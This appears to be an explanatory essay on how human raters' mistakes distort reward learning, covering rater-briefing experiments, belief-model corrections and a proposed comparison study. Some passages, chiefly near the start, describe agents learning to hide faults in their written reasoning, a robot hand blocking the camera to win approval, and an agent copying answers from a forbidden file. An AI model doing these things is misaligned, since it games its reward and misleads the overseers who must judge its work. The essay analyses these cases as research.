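The discussion so far has assumed that raters' verdicts don't affect the agent's reasoning, but in training they do. In the invented example, raters who see the reasoning accept 16 of the 20 faulty runs in which it hides the fault (80%), but only 16 of the 80 in which it reveals the fault (20%). Training on those verdicts teaches the agent to write reasoning that hides faults, whether or not the agent makes fewer of them. Raters who see only the behaviour accept 50% of the first group and 40% of the second, so training on their verdicts puts much less pressure on the agent to hide faults in its reasoning.

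An agent can give misleading reasons without intending to deceive, as with the robot hand that blocked the camera. The models in Wen and colleagues' study apparently learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers in much the same way. But reasoning is easier to change than a camera angle, because the agent writes it directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Their ratings would then give the developer only the agent's own assessment of its work.

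Punishing bad reasoning can also backfire. Suppose two agents set a file's permissions to 777, and only one first writes that this is insecure. A rater may give that agent a lower score because it seems to have known better. Training would then discourage the warning as well as the action, and an agent could improve its score by dropping the warning while still setting the permissions to 777.

Developers can reduce these risks by training on the verdict raters give before they read the reasoning, and using the reasoning to investigate failures. But a shortcut visible only in the reasoning would then go unpunished. If an agent writes that it copied the answers from a forbidden file, for example, a developer could block access to the file or log every attempt to open it. Raters could then penalise the copying itself, and the agent would gain nothing by leaving it out of its reasoning.

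## Whether to inform raters better or to allow for their errors

Most of the remedies so far change what raters see, know or have to answer. Developers could instead have the software allow for raters' mistakes. Suppose a rater rejects the cliff road because they wrongly think it is icy. The developer can tell the rater that the road is dry, or the software can infer this mistake and learn that the rater dislikes crashes, not short roads.

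Informing raters better has far more experimental support than allowing for their errors. The second approach is mostly theoretical, but it might still work when nobody can explain the missing facts to a rater.

### Changing the display, the training or the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on informing raters, in a 2025 study revised in April 2026. They taught people the rewards in the van task, then tried to bring their choices closer to the formula the software used to interpret them, either partial return or regret. Nearly all the segments were three moves long.

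In the first experiment, 124 people each judged 35 to 50 pairs of segments. One group saw each segment's partial return, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers. A developer couldn't normally show raters these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function that the ratings are supposed to reveal. But the experiment shows how far the right information can move people's choices.

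The second experiment instead trained participants to calculate one of the two quantities. They practised on 18 pairs, mostly with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs with no numbers on screen. The third experiment changed only the question, from the usual "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

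The researchers also repeated the training with a different task for raters to judge afterwards, and repeated the rewording with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target formula, and whether the software then more often learned rewards that led to near-optimal behaviour.

| What changed | Target formula | People per group | Match without the change | Match with it | Learned rewards |
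|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 to 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 42 to 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
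| | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question only, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The numbers on screen had a large effect on both groups. Training moved people's choices much closer to partial return but only slightly closer to regret, probably because most of their choices already matched regret. Rewording had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for the question about immediate outcomes.

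With the random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as the rewards on the way. By a more sensitive measure than the one in the table, this question unintentionally moved people significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making was meant to move them towards regret but had no significant effect. Developers who reword a question should therefore test how people interpret it.

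The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their significance tests suggest. The tests compared answers pair by pair, but each person gave about 50 answers, so one unusual rater could noticeably change a group's result. The trained groups also answered a question that matched their training, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so the training may not account for the whole effect.

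The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of the 19 people in the comparison group but only 1 of the 11 trained on regret. This probably made the training look less effective, because nearly everyone who had been trained was compared with only the more careful half of those who hadn't. In the rewording experiment, they excluded 33 of 60 people, a larger share than most developers could discard.

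### When following the formula made the rewards worse

Training people to use partial return changed their choices as intended, but the software learned worse rewards from those choices, probably because of the missing constant that Knox and colleagues had identified. The results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial judgements of pairs in which only one van reached the destination.

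Developers should first choose a formula that can recover the right rewards from the pairs they plan to show raters. Better agreement between raters and software is not enough on its own, because raters who follow a flawed formula pass on its flaws.

The new task tested whether training carries over, which it must if developers are to use it where they don't know the rewards. Participants learned a formula with the van, then learned the rules and rewards of a game about flying a spaceship to Earth. Those trained on partial return applied it in the new game, but those trained on regret matched the regret formula no better than untrained people.

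The researchers suspect that calculating regret and learning a second task tired people. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group did (2.4 against 1.2) and felt less able to calculate their quantity (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is close to "very easy", so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. Untrained people already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

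The software nevertheless learned better rewards from the regret group in the new game. Since their choices hadn't moved towards the formula, this may be luck. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, but have not yet tried this.

### Are raters only repeating a formula?

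Someone might object that these raters just reproduced the software's own formula. If a screen shows that one path scored 4 and the other 2, a rater can pick the 4 without thinking about the driving. Training could have the same effect more slowly, since the practice included feedback on which answers were correct.

Each group's answers fitted its own formula best, which gives some reassurance that the training did more than teach one group the rewards better. If that had been its only effect, that group's answers should have fitted both formulas best. The people who applied partial return to the spaceship game had also learned a method that worked with new rewards, rather than a list of right answers.

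Raters can be taught a formula for combining rewards without being told what the rewards are. A rater who learns to ask "How much could the van still earn?" must still decide how bad it is to hit a roadblock. But these experiments can't show whether raters would keep their own opinions about that, because the researchers told everyone what a roadblock cost.

To test whether training changes raters' values, researchers could secretly tell half the raters that brick roads are expensive and half that they are cheap, then teach everyone the same formula. If the software inferred a high cost from the first group's ratings and a low cost from the second's, the training would have left their values intact.

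Raters may also follow a formula they disagree with. In the original training experiment, people taught partial return rated their agreement with it at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. The instructions for partial return told them not to base their choice on whether the van might score more later, which many people would naturally consider. Their disagreement does no harm if the software treats their answers as reports of what happened in the clip, but treating the answers as the raters' overall opinions would be a mistake.

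### Crediting a rating to what the rater believed

Lang and Forré propose leaving the rater's mistake uncorrected and changing what the software learns from it. If a robot hand blocks the camera and a rater approves because it seems to have grasped a ball, the software should credit the approval to grasping, not to blocking the camera.

Lang and colleagues had earlier described a rater's beliefs as probabilities for every sequence of events that might have occurred. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic for people, and instead assume that raters think in terms of features, which are general properties of a run such as "the program works" or "the program has a security flaw". Let $r_i$ be how much the rater values feature $i$, $f_i$ how strongly the run has it, and $b_i$ how strongly the rater believes the run has it. Then

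$$\text{rating} = \sum_i b_i r_i \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i f_i r_i$$

The software uses the ratings and the rater's beliefs to work out the values $r_i$, then applies those values to what really happened.

Suppose two programs both work and both have a security flaw. The rater values a working program at 3 and a flaw at −5, but notices the flaw only in the first program, so they rate the first −2 and the second 3. Given what the rater noticed in each program, software can infer from the second rating that a working program is worth 3, and then from the first that a flaw is worth −5. It can then correct the second program's score from 3 to −2.

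If the rater misses both flaws, both programs get a 3. A flaw could then be worth −5, 0 or even 5, and no one could tell which from the ratings. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

In their theory, a belief model lists the features, how strongly each run has them, how strongly the rater believes each sample has them, and which values are plausible. It is complete if the ratings leave no ambiguity about how good each run is. In practice, this usually means raters must notice every relevant kind of fault at least some of the time, though they can miss it in many runs.

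Nobody knows a real rater's features exactly, so the theory also allows a substitute belief model. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the other can. A complete model that covers the rater's real one will recover the correct values, even if its features are different. These two requirements conflict to some extent. A model with more features is more likely to cover the rater's, but it has more unknown values to determine from the ratings, so it is less likely to be complete.

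### What it would take to use this in practice

Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the list of features. The software would fit scores to that activity while the model processed a sample the way the rater understood it, then apply the same scores to the model's activity while it processed the full run. Getting the model to share the rater's blind spots is difficult, and they call this the most speculative part of the proposal.

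If a rater made a mistake only because something was out of view, the AI model could allow for the mistake by looking at the same restricted video. If the rater saw everything but misunderstood it, one suggestion is to tell the model to think like a typical human rater, or to use an earlier, less capable version of the model. But a model that can imitate a person's answers may not represent the situation internally as that person does.

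The mathematics also assumes that raters give exact numerical ratings. When raters only choose between samples, the guarantee requires a further condition that most AI models don't meet.

They have not tested the proposal. They recommend starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity in advance and check the prediction. The next step would be tasks in which some evidence is hidden, but people and the AI model understand the visible evidence equally well. Researchers could vary how much is hidden and compare the method with ordinary RLHF. They could separately test whether the AI model's imitation of a rater misses the same faults that real people miss.

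### Inferring beliefs and values together

Some earlier methods estimate the rater's beliefs instead of assuming that the developer knows them. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. If the robot sensibly avoids a living room with a hardwood floor, an owner who doesn't know about the problem may give it a low rating. Ordinary software might infer that the owner wants the robot to enter that room.

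Their method assumes that the owner imagines how the robot ought to behave, given the owner's values and beliefs about what it can do, and rates it by how closely it matches. If the owner would have expected the robot's actions with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the predicted rating is

$$\text{highest possible rating} \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

On a ten-point scale, three actions that each had a 90% probability would get a 9. If one had a probability of only 10%, the rating would fall to 4.3. The software searches for the values and beliefs that best explain all the ratings together.

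Gong and Zhang tested this with simulated raters who misunderstood the robot's controls, for example believing that "up" meant "down". They also ran a study in which a robot's appearance misled people about its abilities. Their method recovered people's preferences better than methods that assumed people's beliefs were correct. Those methods sometimes inferred the opposite of what people wanted.

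*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) applies a related approach to people who control an agent themselves. Its method first learns how they think the controls work, then uses this to interpret what they were trying to do. In simulations, it recovered accurate rewards from misguided attempts when the standard method couldn't.

The software's model of a person's mistakes doesn't have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated a person who underestimated how often moves would go wrong, and the errors in the learned rewards were small when the assumed model behaved much like that person. But a developer who doesn't know what a rater believes may not know how closely the model matches the rater.

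### Why choices alone can't separate values from mistakes

There is a limit to what software can learn by watching people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is consistent with any set of values, provided the person might plan badly enough. Consider two raters who always choose the inland road over the cliff road:

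- One wants the car to arrive safely and chooses whatever serves that aim.
- The other wants the car to crash and always chooses the opposite of what they want.

Their choices will be identical in every comparison, so more comparisons won't show which explanation is right, and software that picks the wrong one will learn to crash the car.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't work here. Reversing both the rater's values and their way of choosing makes the explanation hardly any longer. An even simpler explanation is that the rater values nothing and just picks inland roads. A realistic account of human values and biases is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument depends on how one measures simplicity, and they present it less formally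 than the proof.

Nobody would seriously believe that a rater who keeps choosing safety wants a crash, but we rule this out because of what we assume about people, not because of the rater's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share many of them because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Methods that allow for raters' errors need assumptions about how raters' beliefs affect their ratings. Gong and Zhang assume that people rate highly whatever they believe serves their goals, and Marklund and Van Roy assume that raters prefer the better future according to one fixed set of beliefs. These assumptions are reasonable, but they can still leave two sensible explanations for the same choice. For example, a rater may avoid a cliff road because they think it is icy or because they hate heights.

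Telling the rater that the road is dry could separate these explanations, since only a rater who was worried about ice has a reason to switch. The developer could also ask how likely the rater thinks a crash is. Both tests still assume that people believe what they are told and answer honestly, but those assumptions are easier to accept than a complete theory of how someone turns beliefs into ratings.

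### Costs, assumptions and agents that know more than raters

Informing raters need not take much of their time, and changing the question they are asked takes almost none. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set pay at $15 an hour and paid $7.50 for the training study and $3.75 for the rewording study, so teaching a formula added about 15 minutes per person. That is 5% of a five-hour job, or enough time for 180 to 300 comparisons at the speed Christiano and colleagues recorded.

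Allowing for raters' errors takes no extra time from each rater, and a developer can apply it to ratings collected years ago. But someone has to build and check a model of what raters believe about each new task. The software also has more to estimate, so it may need many more ratings, as it did in Marklund and Van Roy's simulation.

More ratings may not make up for the software's poor estimate of what is hidden. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error in learned rewards when part of the situation is hidden. One part of the limit shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but another is proportional to the error in the software's estimate.

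A bad briefing is also easier to catch than a bad model of the rater's beliefs. A rater who is told that the road is dry can still say no, and a developer can ask why. Software that wrongly attributes a fear of heights to a belief that the road is icy will overrule the rater's real preference, and the rater will probably never find out. Developers should therefore inform raters whenever they know the relevant fact and can explain it quickly.

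More information won't always enable raters to judge very capable agents fairly. If an agent writes a program that no rater can fully understand, a sentence of background won't help them find a subtle security flaw. Software that allows for raters' errors could in principle learn from their ratings of simple programs that they dislike such flaws, then apply that preference to complicated programs where they miss them.

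However, that software needs a reliable way to detect flaws in complicated programs. A developer who had one could often use it to inform raters, by pointing to the faulty line. Allowing for errors has a clear advantage only when the software can detect a problem that nobody can explain to the rater. Even then, the software can't infer what people think of a kind of fault they never notice, even in simple programs.

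### An experiment to compare them

Researchers could compare the two remedies using the cliff road. They would falsely tell some raters that the road is icy. They would tell the others the truth, but those raters would lose a small bonus whenever the car used the cliff road, giving them a real reason to dislike it. Both groups should prefer the inland road, and the researchers would know each group's reason.

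The researchers would train two sets of cars on these choices, one with ordinary software and one with software that allows for errors. They would then tell everyone the truth about the ice, collect new choices, and use those to train a third set with ordinary software. They would train a fourth set on the original choices with the software that allows for errors, also giving it each rater's estimate of how often the car would fall. Each method should have the same number of paid minutes, and the researchers should score each car by the values they gave that group of raters.

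Telling raters the truth should work well here, because one sentence corrects the mistake without changing the real dislike. Software that allows for errors faces the harder test of sending the misinformed raters' cars along the cliff and the other group's cars inland. If it can do so only when given the raters' estimates, developers should routinely ask raters what they believe.

A second version should make the danger depend on the weather, the tyres and the load in a way that would take an hour to explain. The software would have all this information, but the raters would have only a few minutes to read about it. If allowing for errors produced better cars than briefing the raters did, developers would have good reason to invest in that method for agents that know more than their raters can learn.
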